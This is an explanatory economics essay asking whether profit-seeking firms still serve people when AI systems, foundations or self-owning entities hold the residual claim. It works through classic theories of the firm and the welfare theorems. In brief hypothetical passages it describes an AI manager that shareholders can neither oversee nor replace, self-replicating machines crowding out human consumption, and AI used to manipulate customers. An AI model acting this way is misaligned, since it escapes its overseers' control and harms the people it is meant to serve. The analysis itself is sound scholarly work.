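# Whether profit maximization serves humans when the owners of firms are not human

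## What is a residual claimant, and why might it matter whether it is human?

A firm's residual claimant is whoever has a right to the money left after the firm has made all its contractual payments and paid its taxes. In an ordinary company, the residual claimants are the shareholders. Many people share in this claim through a pension fund or savings plan without much noticing. *Data Update 6 for 2026* (Damodaran, 2026), a yearly survey of company accounts, puts the total net income of about 48,000 firms around the world at $6.2 trillion for 2025, on revenues of $72.4 trillion.

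Until recently, economists had little reason to ask whether the residual claimant was human. They have more reason now, because if AI systems come to run companies, those companies might stop serving people. An optimist can reply that markets will still force the companies to pursue profit, and that the profit will still belong to human owners. This reply relies heavily on human ownership, and it doesn't address what happens if the profit belongs to an AI system, to an organization that nobody owns, or to a firm that owns itself.

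### Where $100 of revenue goes

Take an imaginary firm that sells $100 worth of goods in a year, with proportions roughly like those of American business.

| Who receives it | Amount |
|---|---|
| Suppliers (including the cost of replacing worn-out equipment) | $61 |
| Employees | $26 |
| Lenders, as interest | $1 |
| Government, as tax on profit | $2 |
| What remains: profit | $10 |

The last line is based on NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), a dataset of 5,994 American firms whose net profit was 9.74% of sales and whose operating profit, before interest and tax, was 12.82%. Net margins vary widely by sector. Grocery retailers kept $1.32 of every $100 in sales, while semiconductor firms kept $30.45. The wage figure is based on the national accounts. American corporations outside finance added $12,575 billion of value to what they bought in during 2024, according to the Bureau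 of Economic Analysis' *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business* (2025), and paid employees $8,451 billion, according to its companion series on compensation (2026). Employees therefore received about 67% of the value added, so the imaginary firm pays them $26 of the $39 it adds. The split between interest and tax is invented.

Suppliers, employees and lenders have contracts that state what they will get, but shareholders do not. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) gave the standard definition of residual claimants as those who contract for the rights to net cash flows, and who therefore bear the risk that income and promised payments will differ. The residual is R − (S + W + I + T), where R is revenue and S, W, I and T are payments to suppliers, workers, lenders and the tax office.

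Suppose sales fall by 5%, to $95, while the bills for supplies, wages and interest stay the same. Profit before tax drops from $12 to $7. At the same tax rate of one sixth, the shareholders receive about $5.83, which is 42% less than before. If sales instead rise to $105, the shareholders receive about $14.17, while the workers and the bank still receive the same amounts.

Fama and Jensen argue that placing most of the uncertainty on one group, the residual claimants, saves money because everybody else can then spend less on monitoring the firm and rewriting their contracts. They add that, in exchange for a specified payment, the other parties agree that the firm may use the resources they supply to satisfy the residual claimants' interests. An employee on a fixed wage, for example, has in effect agreed to work toward somebody else's profit. This is a large concession, and it is the main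 reason to care who the claimants are.

Equity is the residual claim itself, usually divided into shares. The firm need not pay shareholders the whole $10 at once. It might send them $6 as payout, which means dividends (a cash sum on each share) or repurchases of its own shares, and keep $4 as retained earnings to reinvest. Shareholders can still gain from the $4 if it raises the value of their shares. Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) lists the share in profits and the growth in share value among the shareholder's benefits, along with a collective right to withdraw the capital and liquidate the company.

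"Profit" also has two meanings. The $10 is accounting profit. To get economic profit, economists also subtract the return that the shareholders could have earned by investing their money elsewhere at equal risk. If they have $80 in the firm and could earn 10% elsewhere, the normal return on their capital is $8 and economic profit is $2. If they had $120 in the firm, the same $10 would be an economic loss of $2.

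Losses of this sort are common. Damodaran finds that only 29% of firms worldwide earn a return on equity above its cost, though he warns that judging by a single year's earnings is unfair to young and growing companies. In textbook theory, rivals enter any industry that offers an economic profit until that profit is gone, but the normal return remains because nobody would supply the capital without it. Somebody therefore collects the $8 even under perfect competition, so the question of who collects it arises with or without monopoly.

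### The right to decide what contracts leave open

An owner has a right to make decisions as well as a claim to money. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), started from the observation that listing every possible use of an asset in a contract is costly. Contracts therefore specify only some rights, and the rest, called residual rights, go to whoever buys them. Grossman and Hart defined ownership as the purchase of these residual rights. Economists call holding them residual control.

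Hart (2017) illustrates the idea in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, with a power plant next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter because high-ash coal is cheap to dig but expensive to burn, and the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner therefore decides which coal to supply, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no other supplier to turn to. If the plant's owner had bought the mine beforehand, the same gap in the contract would have left the decision to the plant's owner.

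In a large company the shareholders exercise residual control mostly by choosing directors, who decide nearly everything else. An ordinary share carries both a claim on profit and a vote, but the two can be separated. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, in which the investor often took full control if the start-up did badly and gave up most control rights if it did very well.

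A claim to a firm's profits can be worth little without control of the firm. Hart's investor worries that the manager of the mine will pay herself a large salary, or reinvest the profits and never pay a dividend. Asking whether a firm's owner is human therefore means asking about both the claim and the control, because a person may hold the shares while someone or something else decides whether they ever pay out.

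### The optimist's argument

With these terms the hopeful view of AI-run companies fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Competition makes firms maximize profit.
2. Profit goes to the shareholders.
3. The shareholders are people, or act for people, as a pension fund does.
4. So firms work for people.

Premise 3 is the one in question. The first two also have weaknesses, but these are old and do not depend on AI. On premise 1, Fama and Jensen hold that the form of organization that survives in any activity is the one that delivers what customers demand at the lowest price while covering its costs. Firms under this pressure can still do badly, and Damodaran's 29% suggests that many do. On premise 2, managers who own little of the firm may act against the shareholders' interests, and Fama and Jensen's paper is largely about the boards and hierarchies that keep them in check.

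Premise 3 could become false while the first two premises stayed true. Lower costs raise the residual whoever collects it. An AI system that owned the $100 firm would gain from cheaper production just as a retired teacher would, and by Fama and Jensen's test the firm would be as likely to survive. On this account, market selection depends on costs and prices, not on what the claimant later does with the money, so it does not keep premise 3 true.

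The argument may still hold if the shareholders are not human. They received only $10 of the $100, and customers, workers and taxpayers may also benefit from the firm. Damodaran's defence of profit as a goal relies on some of these groups. He sides with Milton Friedman, the economist who argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of a business is to increase its profits, and he thinks that managers who answer to everyone answer to no one. But he relies on laws, imperfect as they are, to keep profit-seeking firms in line with social aims, and ultimately on consumers and voters, who need not own any shares.

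The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "people" in line 4 might mean the people who hold shares, or people in general. The premises support only the first reading. To support the second, the optimist needs a further claim about how widely people hold shares, or about what happens to the income of those who do.

### Owners with no human behind them

Many shareholders are organizations, but that alone does not undermine premise 3. A pension fund has no needs of its own, but its money ends up with pensioners. The same is true of a holding company with human shareholders. The term "non-human owner" applies only to a residual claimant with no human behind it who receives the benefit. This can happen in at least three ways.

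The most literal case is an AI owner, an AI system that holds equity or assets and decides how the income is used. Suppose the $100 firm is an online shop and an AI system holds all its shares in its own name. The $10 goes into the system's account, and the system may buy computing power or another shop, or leave the money there. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes one legal route by which this might happen. To make AI agents answerable for the harm they do, lawmakers could let them sue and be sued as corporations can. An agent would then need assets in its own name, so that a court had something to seize. A measure meant to protect people who deal with AI systems would therefore also create AI owners. Whether any legal system allows this today is discussed later.

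An ownerless entity is much more familiar. It has assets and income, but no person has a right to its profits. Fama and Jensen give the example of nonprofits such as private universities, which they say have no residual claims. Donors would hesitate to give if shareholders could take the gift out as a dividend. The law therefore imposes a nondistribution constraint, under which a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it to those who control it. If a foundation held every share in the $100 firm, the foundation would receive the $10, and its trustees would decide how to spend it but could not keep it. Sick people or students might benefit a great deal, but they could not demand the money by voting out the board, as shareholders can.

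The self-owning organization is the strangest of the three. The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen described one in a 1986 story, which Reyes (2021) retells in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Rupert Personless and his partners start a company to make widgets. It grows and goes public, the founders retire, and professional managers take over. Then the Personless Corporation buys back all its stock, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. It goes on making widgets, enforcing its contracts, giving to local charities and supporting political candidates who favour its business. Dan-Cohen meant the story to test ideas about corporate personhood, and some legal scholars have since found it implausible. Reyes replies that blockchain technology and machine learning now make near versions of it possible. A ring of firms could have a similar effect. If firm A held the controlling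 shares of B, B those of C, and C those of A, a dividend could travel round the ring without reaching a person.

### Managing a firm and owning it

In the Personless Corporation, the buyback removes the owners and computers replace the managers. Either change could happen without the other, but discussions of AI-run companies often conflate them.

Fama and Jensen distinguish bearing residual risk from making decisions. They divide any business decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result and handing out rewards. Managers mostly propose and carry out decisions, while boards approve them and check the results. An AI system could take over the managers' steps, or even all four, and the $10 left over would still belong to the shareholders.

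Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction that someone might give an AI agent, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. If the agent does this for a client, the $1 million belongs to the client, even if he understood little of what the agent did. If the agent trades with its own assets, the money belongs to the agent, though the purchases, prices and customers could be identical.

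Slate Star Codex's blog essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) shows how easily an AI manager can be confused with an AI residual claimant. It describes an end point of "intelligent corporations controlled by nobody but themselves" and, on the way there, an automated investment fund that no human manages. The fund's customers still send it money and hope to get more back, so humans remain its residual claimants. By the definitions used here, the fund is an AI manager, and premise 3 still holds for it.

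In practice the two cases could be hard to distinguish. Hart's worry about the mine manager who reinvests everything also applies to an AI manager, even one with no use for a large salary. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions that developers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, which means nobody can be sure what the system is optimizing. Shareholders who could neither follow an AI manager's decisions nor replace it would keep their legal claim but might not receive a dividend for a long time. That is a failure of control under human ownership, and it calls for different remedies from a case in which no human has a claim.

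### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

The optimist's argument raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Both depend on what it means for a firm to serve people. Here it means, roughly, that the firm's activity leaves people better supplied with what they want, whether through its goods, the incomes it pays or the public revenue it provides.

One question is whether a firm needs human owners to serve people reliably. If it does, a firm that passes to a non-human owner stops serving people, or serves them only by luck. A single well-documented kind of firm that serves people well without human owners would count against a strict version of this claim. Nonprofits are worth checking as a possible example, although a hospital with human trustees and human patients is quite different from a group of automated companies trading with one another.

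The other question is whether human ownership is sufficient. If it is, people can let AI systems run everything else as long as they keep their shares. Hadfield and Koh summarize a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that gives some reason to think people could own the firms and still end up with little. In the model, machines can produce either consumption goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and the market cannot perfectly tell them from machines that work as intended. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. In that summary, the problem starts when prices fail to direct resources, and it is not obvious that human ownership would fix this.

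## Why do investors own most large firms?

Someone has to hold the residual claim, the right to what is left after a firm pays its other obligations. In most large firms, the people who supplied the capital hold it. From the 1970s onward, economists worked out why, mostly by comparing the costs of having different kinds of owners. They were not thinking about AI systems, but in each of their arguments the owner has a job, so we can ask whether a machine could do that job and whether it requires a human.

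### The monitor who keeps what is left

In a 1972 paper, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz began with team production, in which several people make something together and it is hard to measure how much each one contributed. Suppose five people load trucks and split the pay equally. If one slacks off and the team earns $100 less, he loses only $20 but gets all the benefit of the extra rest. Everyone faces the same temptation, so the team does less work than its members would like.

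Somebody could watch the team, but the watcher might slack off too. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of students who write a research paper together under a leader who cannot dismiss shirkers. The leader has little reason to look for shirkers, because it would mean quarrelling with people who will be classmates for some time. In what Alchian and Demsetz called the classical firm, the monitor has more authority and keeps the residual. If she gets another $100 of work out of the team, she keeps the $100, so nobody needs to watch her. She is a party to every contract, can renegotiate each one separately, and can sell her position.

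An AI system could plausibly do the monitor's job, and might read every log and invoice where a human would sample a few. The argument does require a monitor who acts to increase the residual, because otherwise the reward has no effect, but it doesn't matter what the monitor spends the money on.

Still, skill at monitoring does not seem to determine who owns large firms. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) observes that plant foremen and division chiefs ought to be good monitors of management, yet employees rarely own large firms. In the United States and Britain, the owners are often scattered small shareholders, who monitor management rather badly. An AI system's skill at supervision would therefore be an advantage, but probably not a decisive one.

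### What outside shareholders cost, and who pays

A monitor who owns the whole firm must also finance it, and few people can finance a large firm alone. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) worked out what happens when she sells shares to outsiders. When a manager owns every share, each dollar the firm spends on thicker carpets costs her a dollar. If she sells 5% of the shares, it costs her only 95 cents, so she spends a little more on carpets.

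Jensen and Meckling use the term agency costs for the losses that arise when a manager runs a firm on behalf of its shareholders. These costs are the sum of three items: the money shareholders spend on monitoring the manager, the money the manager spends on guarantees of good behaviour (known as bonding), and the loss that remains because neither works perfectly.

In their simplest case, which has no monitoring or bonding, the seller bears the entire loss. Let α be the fraction of the shares he keeps, and V′ the value of the firm once buyers have allowed for his extra spending. The buyers pay (1 − α)V′, so his wealth after the sale is

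(1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′.

Suppose the firm is worth $1,000,000 with a single owner, and buyers expect this to fall to $950,000 if he sells 40%. They pay $380,000 and his remaining shares are worth $570,000, so he is $50,000 poorer, though he also enjoys the perks the firm buys, such as carpets. He will sell if he has a good enough use for the cash, which is why outside share ownership survives despite its costs.

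Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict between managers and outside shareholders was probably that a manager with a smaller stake puts less effort into finding new ventures. They saw this as a bigger problem than spending on perks such as carpets. Their list of perks also includes friendly staff, charitable gifts and "a larger than optimal computer to play with", which would suit an AI manager too.

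Substituting an AI system for the outside owners in this model is even easier. Jensen and Meckling assume that an outside owner gains nothing from the firm except through wealth or cash flows. An AI shareholder could fit this description more closely than a person who likes the company's products. A footnote describes property rights as rights that human beings possess, but this remark criticizes people who contrast property rights with human rights, and no step in the proof uses it. The proof requires a manager who responds to his own stake and buyers whose guesses are right on average.

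Demsetz (1983), in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, disagreed with part of this. He argued that absentee owners care only about profit because they get no pleasure from what happens at the firm, whereas an owner who manages her own firm may indulge herself at work. His example is the elder Henry Ford, who enjoyed dominating his colleagues while his company declined, and who kept his post because he owned the company. An AI system that ran its own firm according to some fixed preference would resemble Ford. One that held small stakes in a thousand firms would be much closer to an absentee owner, although such owners also find it costly to monitor managers.

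### Having something to lose

Fama and Jensen explain why small and large firms have different kinds of owner. In a small firm, one or two people usually have most of the knowledge needed for decisions, so it is most efficient for the same people to make decisions and check them. Outside shareholders would have little protection against them, so the shares stay with the decision makers, their families and sometimes close business associates.

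Under this arrangement, the firm has to choose its managers partly for their wealth and their willingness to risk it. Managers with most of their savings in one firm also tend to avoid risky projects, including some that would make its products cheaper.

In a large firm, many people have the relevant knowledge, and more money is at risk. The residual claimants need enough wealth to pay for risky assets and back the promises made to everybody else. It helps if they need no other role in the firm, because they can then spread their money over many firms. A loss that would ruin a baker who owns one bakery hardly matters to an investor who has only a thousandth of her savings in the business.

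However capable an AI owner is, it can absorb losses only if it has assets that creditors can reach. If it has $10 million in its own account, it can absorb a loss of $10 million, and a supplier deciding whether to give it credit doesn't need to know how the loss would feel. An AI owner might also take more risks than the baker, since it has no retirement to protect. That could be good for investment but bad for lenders, who share the losses if a gamble fails but not the winnings if it succeeds.

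Risk may matter less than this suggests. Hansmann points to the family farms that produce most of America's staple grain. They need a lot of capital, sell in volatile markets and often depend on a single crop, so outside investors could spread the risk far better. Yet large corporate farms have not noticeably displaced them. He thinks this is because seasonal work limits economies of scale and families who own their farms work hard.

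### Why investors want votes

Grossman and Hart modeled who ought to hold residual control, the right to make decisions that a contract leaves open. In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can describe, such as the effort of setting up a well-run firm. Later, the owner of each asset has residual control over it. The managers can then renegotiate, and Grossman and Hart assume an equal split of the gains.

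Let B be a manager's benefit after paying for an investment, and B′ the change in B from investing slightly more. It would be best for the pair if the manager invested until B′ was zero, given that they will eventually reach a deal. But the manager's bargaining position also depends on what would happen without a deal, so he invests until

½B′(no deal) + ½B′(deal) = 0.

When a contract leaves something out, ownership affects how much each side invests. In Grossman and Hart's example, a publisher and a printer have a contract that doesn't mention a second print run. Suppose an extra $1 of advance promotion would bring the publisher $1.60 if the second run goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. The dollar is worth spending, but the printer owns the press and can refuse the run. The publisher would have to share the gain with him, so she expects only 80 cents back and doesn't spend the dollar.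 If she owned the press, she could order the run herself and receive the full $1.60, though the printer would then have less reason to invest in his side of the business.

Grossman and Hart conclude that one party should own both firms' assets when its investment matters much more than the other's, and that separate ownership works better when both investments matter somewhat. They checked this against American insurance. An agent who owns his client list can move his clients to a rival insurer, so he is less likely to lose the benefit of his work to keep them. Such agents brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent's service, compared with about 12% in life insurance, where clients switch less.

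By the same reasoning, investors who expect a manager to divert a project's returns to himself will withhold some of their funds, so he may have to give them some control to get the money. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, adds the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that a board that answers to shareholders is the only safeguard they can get. Other suppliers can often protect themselves by contract, but shareholders as a group provide general-purpose money not tied to any particular asset.

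An AI system that put $10 million into the project would run the same danger and could ask for the same votes.

### The lowest sum of costs

Hansmann combined these considerations into a general theory. He calls everyone who deals with a firm its patrons, whether they supply capital, labour or materials or buy its products. In principle anyone could own a firm, but owners are nearly always one group of its patrons. He calls an ordinary company a "capital cooperative", since its owners are the patrons who supply its capital.

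Each group faces costs when it deals with a firm that others own. The firm may have market power over the group, or may exploit patrons who have already committed themselves or who know less than it does. A very long contract can also expose both sides to inflation and other changes that neither can predict. A group that owns the firm largely avoids these costs, because a firm has little reason to exploit its owners. But the owners then have to bear risk, control the managers and reach decisions together.

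Hansmann's claim is that ownership tends to go to the group j with the lowest value of

O(j) + Σᵢ K(i, j).

Here O(j) is the cost of ownership when group j owns the firm, and K(i, j) is group i's cost of contracting with a firm that j owns. The sum is over all the groups.

An imaginary manufacturer has two groups of patrons, investors and workers. The costs are in millions of dollars a year and leave out risk-bearing for simplicity.

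| Owner | Controlling managers | Deciding together | Workers' contracting costs | Capital suppliers' contracting costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Workers | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The workers lose $4 million under investor ownership because many of their skills are useful only in this firm, which can therefore underpay them. If the workers own the firm, it has to borrow nearly all its capital, and lenders charge more because they worry that the owners will gamble with the money or pay it out to themselves. Hansmann notes that regulators can prevent this in life insurance, where a company's assets are mostly financial and fairly easy to assess. Such regulation has failed for most other firms, and what has worked is making some suppliers of capital the owners. In this example, investor ownership costs $7 million and worker ownership costs $12 million.

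Now suppose the firm is a law practice. It needs little capital, so the lenders' costs fall from $6 million to $0.5 million. The lawyers do similar work, so the cost of deciding together falls from $5 million to $1 million. The total under worker ownership is now $2.5 million, which is lower than the total under investor ownership even if the investors' row stays the same. Law firms usually belong to their senior lawyers.

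The cost of deciding together has a large effect in both cases, and Hansmann thinks it does in real firms too. Suppose that closing one plant would add $3 million to profit. A shareholder with 1% of the firm gains $30,000 and one with 2% gains $60,000, so both vote for it. If the workers own the firm, those at that plant will fight the closure. The majority might also approve a closure that costs the losers more than everyone else gains, since majority voting follows the median voter and ignores how much each person stands to lose.

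Firms with two or three owners often manage to combine people with different interests. Hansmann finds that when firms have more owners, those owners nearly always have very similar stakes. Some leading law firms used to divide their earnings strictly by the partners' ages, apparently to avoid arguments. Hansmann admits that few people have rigorously measured any of these costs, and he mostly infers their size from who owns what.

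Investors easily agree on what they want from a firm, however complicated it is, because their shares give them all an interest in the same thing, money. AI shareholders could agree just as easily, whatever each one meant to do with its dividends. They would disagree if some of them also bought computing power from the firm, because those buyers would want low prices. Human shareholders who also work for a firm have similarly divided interests.

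### An owner with no other dealings with the firm

Hansmann also considers a true outsider, who controls a firm and takes its profit but supplies no capital and has no other dealings with it. Such owners are rare. His theory suggests this is because ownership saves contracting costs only for the group that owns the firm, so an outsider, who has no such costs, would save nothing and leave everyone else's costs unchanged.

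An AI owner might be an outsider of this kind. Suppose one AI system becomes the manufacturer's sole owner and supervises managers so well that the supervision costs only $0.5 million. It has no co-owners to argue with.

| Owner | Controlling managers | Deciding together | Workers' contracting costs | Capital suppliers' contracting costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system without capital | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10.5 |
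| AI system with its own capital | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |

Without capital, the AI system is a worse owner than ordinary investors, whose costs totaled $7 million. Its skill saves $2.5 million in ownership costs, but lenders' fears add $6 million. With its own capital, it is a better owner than the investors. The figures are invented, but they show that on this theory an AI system would need money more than intelligence.

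In Hansmann's theory, a firm can also reduce contracting costs by owning its patrons. A manufacturer can buy its supplier, for example, but it cannot buy its workers, because that would be slavery. A firm can own the software that does its work, so it has less reason to give ownership to an AI worker than to a human one. However, separately owned suppliers often have stronger incentives to perform well, and the same might be true of AI systems.

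### Do shareholders own the firm at all?

Some legal scholars, including David Ciepley, Simon Deakin and Jean-Philippe Robé, object to saying that investors own firms. They hold that shareholders own only their shares, and that a company, as a legal person, can't be owned. A shareholder in an airline, for example, can't sell one of its engines. The economist John Kay tested Amazon's shareholders against eleven features of ownership listed by the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré. He found that they fully satisfied two rather minor ones, partly satisfied three, and failed the other six. An English appeal judge also held in 1948 that owning shares does not legally make anyone a part owner of the business.

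Langlois sets out these arguments to answer them. On his reading, the judge meant only that shareholders do not directly own the company's assets, which nobody disputes. When the House of Lords returned to that remark in 2003, one of its judges added that a company is both a legal person and something its shareholders own. Langlois also rejects the idea that ownership is a list of separate rights. He prefers an older view, in which an owner keeps any rights that law and contract have not removed. For shareholders, these include the right to elect the board and a claim on the residual. Managers have far more control in practice, but he thinks this is why they should not also have the legal rights of owners.

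This reply seems right if ownership means residual control plus a residual claim. The disagreement is then largely about the word "ownership", since both sides accept that shareholders receive the dividends and elect the directors. The critics are still right that these powers are quite limited, which matters to anyone who relies on human ownership to make firms serve people. Many critics also argue that directors should look after workers and others as well as shareholders. That needs a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from the claim that nobody owns the company.

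The dispute over whether shareholders own the company also doesn't make much difference to AI owners. If the critics are right, an AI system that bought every share would not own the company, but it would still collect the dividends and choose the board.

### Lower costs for whom?

All these arguments are about which kind of ownership wastes least. They don't show that the owner's gain benefits any human being. Demsetz traces that idea to the theory of prices, where economists define the household as the place where people consume and the firm as the place where production for others happens. Profit matters because it adds to the household budgets of the firm's owners, which lets them consume more. An AI owner can satisfy every condition about monitoring, risk, capital and agreement without having a household.

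In the manufacturing example, replacing the investors with an AI system that has its own capital cuts total costs from $7 million to $4.5 million, while the workers' costs stay at $4 million. The entire saving comes from cheaper ownership, so it goes first to the AI system, which keeps whatever it doesn't have to share. The old shareholders might get part of it by selling their shares at a good price, and customers might get part of it if competition forced the firm to charge less.

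Hansmann expects the lowest-cost form of ownership to prevail wherever ownership is easy to reassign and the law doesn't strongly favor one form. Under those conditions, the AI system would tend to end up owning the firm, even if it never spent its share of the $2.5 million on anything a person wanted.

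## Do the theorems about efficient markets assume that people own the firms?

Economists often cite two results, the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, to support the claim that profit-seeking firms serve people. The first is that competitive markets waste nothing. The second is that a government can combine competitive markets with almost any distribution of income it likes. Both hold in a mathematical model of a whole economy, which Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu developed in the 1950s. The model specifies who receives each firm's profit, so we can check whether those recipients have to be human.

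### Where the profit goes

Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, start with a list of commodities, counting the same good at a different place or date as a different commodity. A production plan yⱼ for firm j lists the quantity of each commodity, with outputs positive and inputs negative. Its profit at prices p is p·yⱼ, the value of the outputs minus the value of the inputs. Each firm takes prices as given and chooses its most profitable plan.

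Each consumer i starts with some goods ζᵢ and a share αᵢⱼ of the profit of firm j. For every firm, the shares sum to one across consumers:

Σᵢ αᵢⱼ = 1.

The consumer then chooses the bundle xᵢ that she likes best among those that satisfy her budget:

p·xᵢ ≤ p·ζᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(p·yⱼ).

The last term is her income from profits. Wages are on the left because Arrow and Debreu treat labour as negative consumption. A teacher who earns $50,000, rents out a field for $2,000 and owns a thousandth of a firm that makes $3 million in profit can spend $55,000, of which $3,000 comes from profits. The economy is in equilibrium when no good has more demand than supply, and any good left over has a price of zero.

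In Arrow and Debreu's model, every dollar of profit goes into some consumer's budget, with no retained earnings and no manager who might divert the money. Premise 2 of the optimist's argument, that profit goes to the shareholders, is therefore true by construction. The model doesn't guarantee premise 3, that the shareholders are people or act for people. Arrow and Debreu describe consumers as "typically families or individuals but including also institutional consumers". A foundation could be a consumer, and so could an AI owner, as long as it can rank the bundles it might buy and meets some technical conditions, including that it never has everything it wants.

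Other work shows that the mathematics puts few limits on who the parties can be. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026) has versions of both welfare theorems for an economy whose producers are language-model agents and whose consumer is the firm that coordinates them. Much earlier, *On the Existence and Optimality of Competitive Equilibrium for a Slave Economy* applied the same type of theory to a society in which some people were the property of others. The model takes as given who the owners are and what they may own, so an equilibrium can exist even under terrible laws.

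### The first theorem and its proof

An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. According to the first theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if every consumer's preferences are locally nonsatiated, meaning that close to any bundle of goods there is another that the consumer prefers. The theorem also assumes that there is a market for everything people care about and that prices account for side effects such as pollution.

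To prove it, suppose the economy could produce a different allocation that Ann prefers and nobody likes less.

1. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her income. Otherwise she would have bought it already.
2. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their income. If Bob's cost less, he could use the change to buy something slightly better still, and he would have done so already.
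3. Add up these costs over all consumers. Since each firm's shares sum to one, total income is the value of everyone's starting goods plus the profit of all firms. The new bundles x′ therefore satisfy Σᵢ p·x′ᵢ > Σᵢ p·ζᵢ + Σⱼ p·yⱼ.
4. The new bundles have to come from the same starting goods and some other production plans y′. Those plans must then earn more in total than the old ones, so at least one firm missed a more profitable plan. But the firms were already maximizing profit, which is a contradiction.

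Only step 2 uses the premise that consumers always want more. Ownership enters in step 3, where the individual shares drop out of the sum, so the proof works whether a teacher or an AI system holds a given share. The proof fails if some of the profit reaches no consumer, which could happen if firms own one another in a ring and the ring buys nothing for itself.

*Welfare Economics* (1987), an entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives a version with firms and prices but no consumers. If all prices are positive and every firm maximizes profit, the firms together cannot produce more of one good without producing less of another or using more inputs. If they could, the change would raise their total profit at those prices, so at least one firm would not have been maximizing its profit. Profit maximization therefore prevents this kind of waste even without owners, but it doesn't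 determine which goods the firms should make.

### Food and computing

Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy, and each unit can make either one unit of food or one unit of computing. People want only food. An AI owner spends all its money on computing. Competition from new firms keeps the price of everything at $1 per unit.

If people own all the energy, they have $100 to spend and get 100 units of food. If the AI system owns 60% of the energy, it gets 60 units of computing and people get 40 units of food. The firms are maximizing profit in both cases, because they break even and can do no better at these prices.

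Both outcomes are Pareto efficient if the AI system counts as a consumer. When people have 40 units of food, they can get another unit only if the AI system gives up a unit of computing. When people have all 100, the AI system can get a unit of computing only if they give up a unit of food.

If only human welfare counts, producing just 40 units of food is no longer efficient. Moving the other 60 units of energy into food would help people, and no one whose welfare counts would lose. The proof fails because step 2 no longer covers the AI system. Its new bundle contains no computing and costs $60 less than its income, which offsets the extra $60 of food.

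Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, explicitly builds the choice of who counts into the theorem. Humans always count. A non-human system counts if the analyst labels it an "agent", because it makes its own economic decisions, or a "welfare subject", for example because it may be sentient. It does not count if the analyst labels it a "tool" or a "delegate", which is a system that chooses on a person's behalf. Perrier proves a version of the first theorem for any labels fixed in advance, and notes that an allocation can be efficient under one set of labels but not another.

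This works less well for an AI owner whose welfare we want to ignore, because Perrier's proof holds each tool's bundle fixed in every comparison. If the AI system in the example were a tool, the proof would consider only alternatives in which it still has its 60 units of computing, and 40 units of food would count as efficient. But people would presumably want to know whether it should have the 60 units at all.

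Some of Perrier's other conditions can fail no matter who owns the firm. One is that no system may change people's beliefs or preferences unless prices or regulation account for it. A firm that uses AI to manipulate its customers could sell them cheap goods and still leave them worse off. The theorem also fails when machines copy themselves, as they do in Ely and Szentes' model.

### An owner that never spends

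Now suppose the AI system owns 60 units of energy and wants nothing. If it leaves the energy idle, the food firms still maximize profit, but people get only 40 units of food and nobody gets anything else. This is inefficient even if the AI system's welfare counts, since people could use its energy without making it worse off.

| Ownership of the energy | Food | Computing | Efficient if the AI counts? | Efficient if only people count? |
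|---|---|---|---|---|
| People own 100% | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| AI owns 60% and wants computing | 40 | 60 | Yes | No |
| AI owns 60% and wants nothing | 40 | 0 | No | No |

If the AI system instead sells its energy and doesn't spend the money, all 100 units are for sale, but people can afford only 40 units of food. When the price of energy falls, they can still afford only 40, because they live by selling energy and their income falls too. At a price of zero, they would want unlimited food. No price clears the market, which helps explain why Arrow and Debreu need the premise to prove that an equilibrium exists.

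The premise is less demanding than it sounds. Arrow and Debreu note that consumers may have a point at which they want nothing more, as long as the economy cannot produce enough to get them there. An AI owner that would want nothing beyond a trillion units of computing therefore satisfies the premise in an economy with only 100 units of energy. Next year's computing is a commodity in the model, so saving up for it counts as spending income. An AI owner that saved forever and never bought anything would be a problem. How AI owners might really use their profits is a question for later.

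### Owning the firms or owning the energy

Who owns the firms makes no difference in the example so far. Suppose the AI system owns every firm and people own all the energy. The firms earn only enough to cover their costs, so the AI system has no income and people get 100 units of food. If people instead own every firm and the AI system owns 60% of the energy, people get 40 units.

Economic profit falls to zero assuming constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and free entry, which means that anyone can start a competing firm. All income then goes to whoever owns the scarce inputs. Arrow and Debreu do allow firms to earn a profit. They say the standard explanation is that a firm may have inputs of its own that it cannot sell on the market. For example, a firm with a secret process might earn a profit that is really income from the process.

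Real shares still earn the normal return on capital, and an AI system that bought a whole company would also gain control of scarce inputs such as its machines, land and patents. A law that stopped AI systems from owning shares but let them own power stations and computer chips directly might leave them with most of the same income.

Constant returns might also be a bad assumption for firms run by AI. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could generate training data as they work and use it to improve, so a firm's costs might fall as it produces more. Large firms could then keep out smaller rivals and earn lasting profits, so who owned them would matter again.

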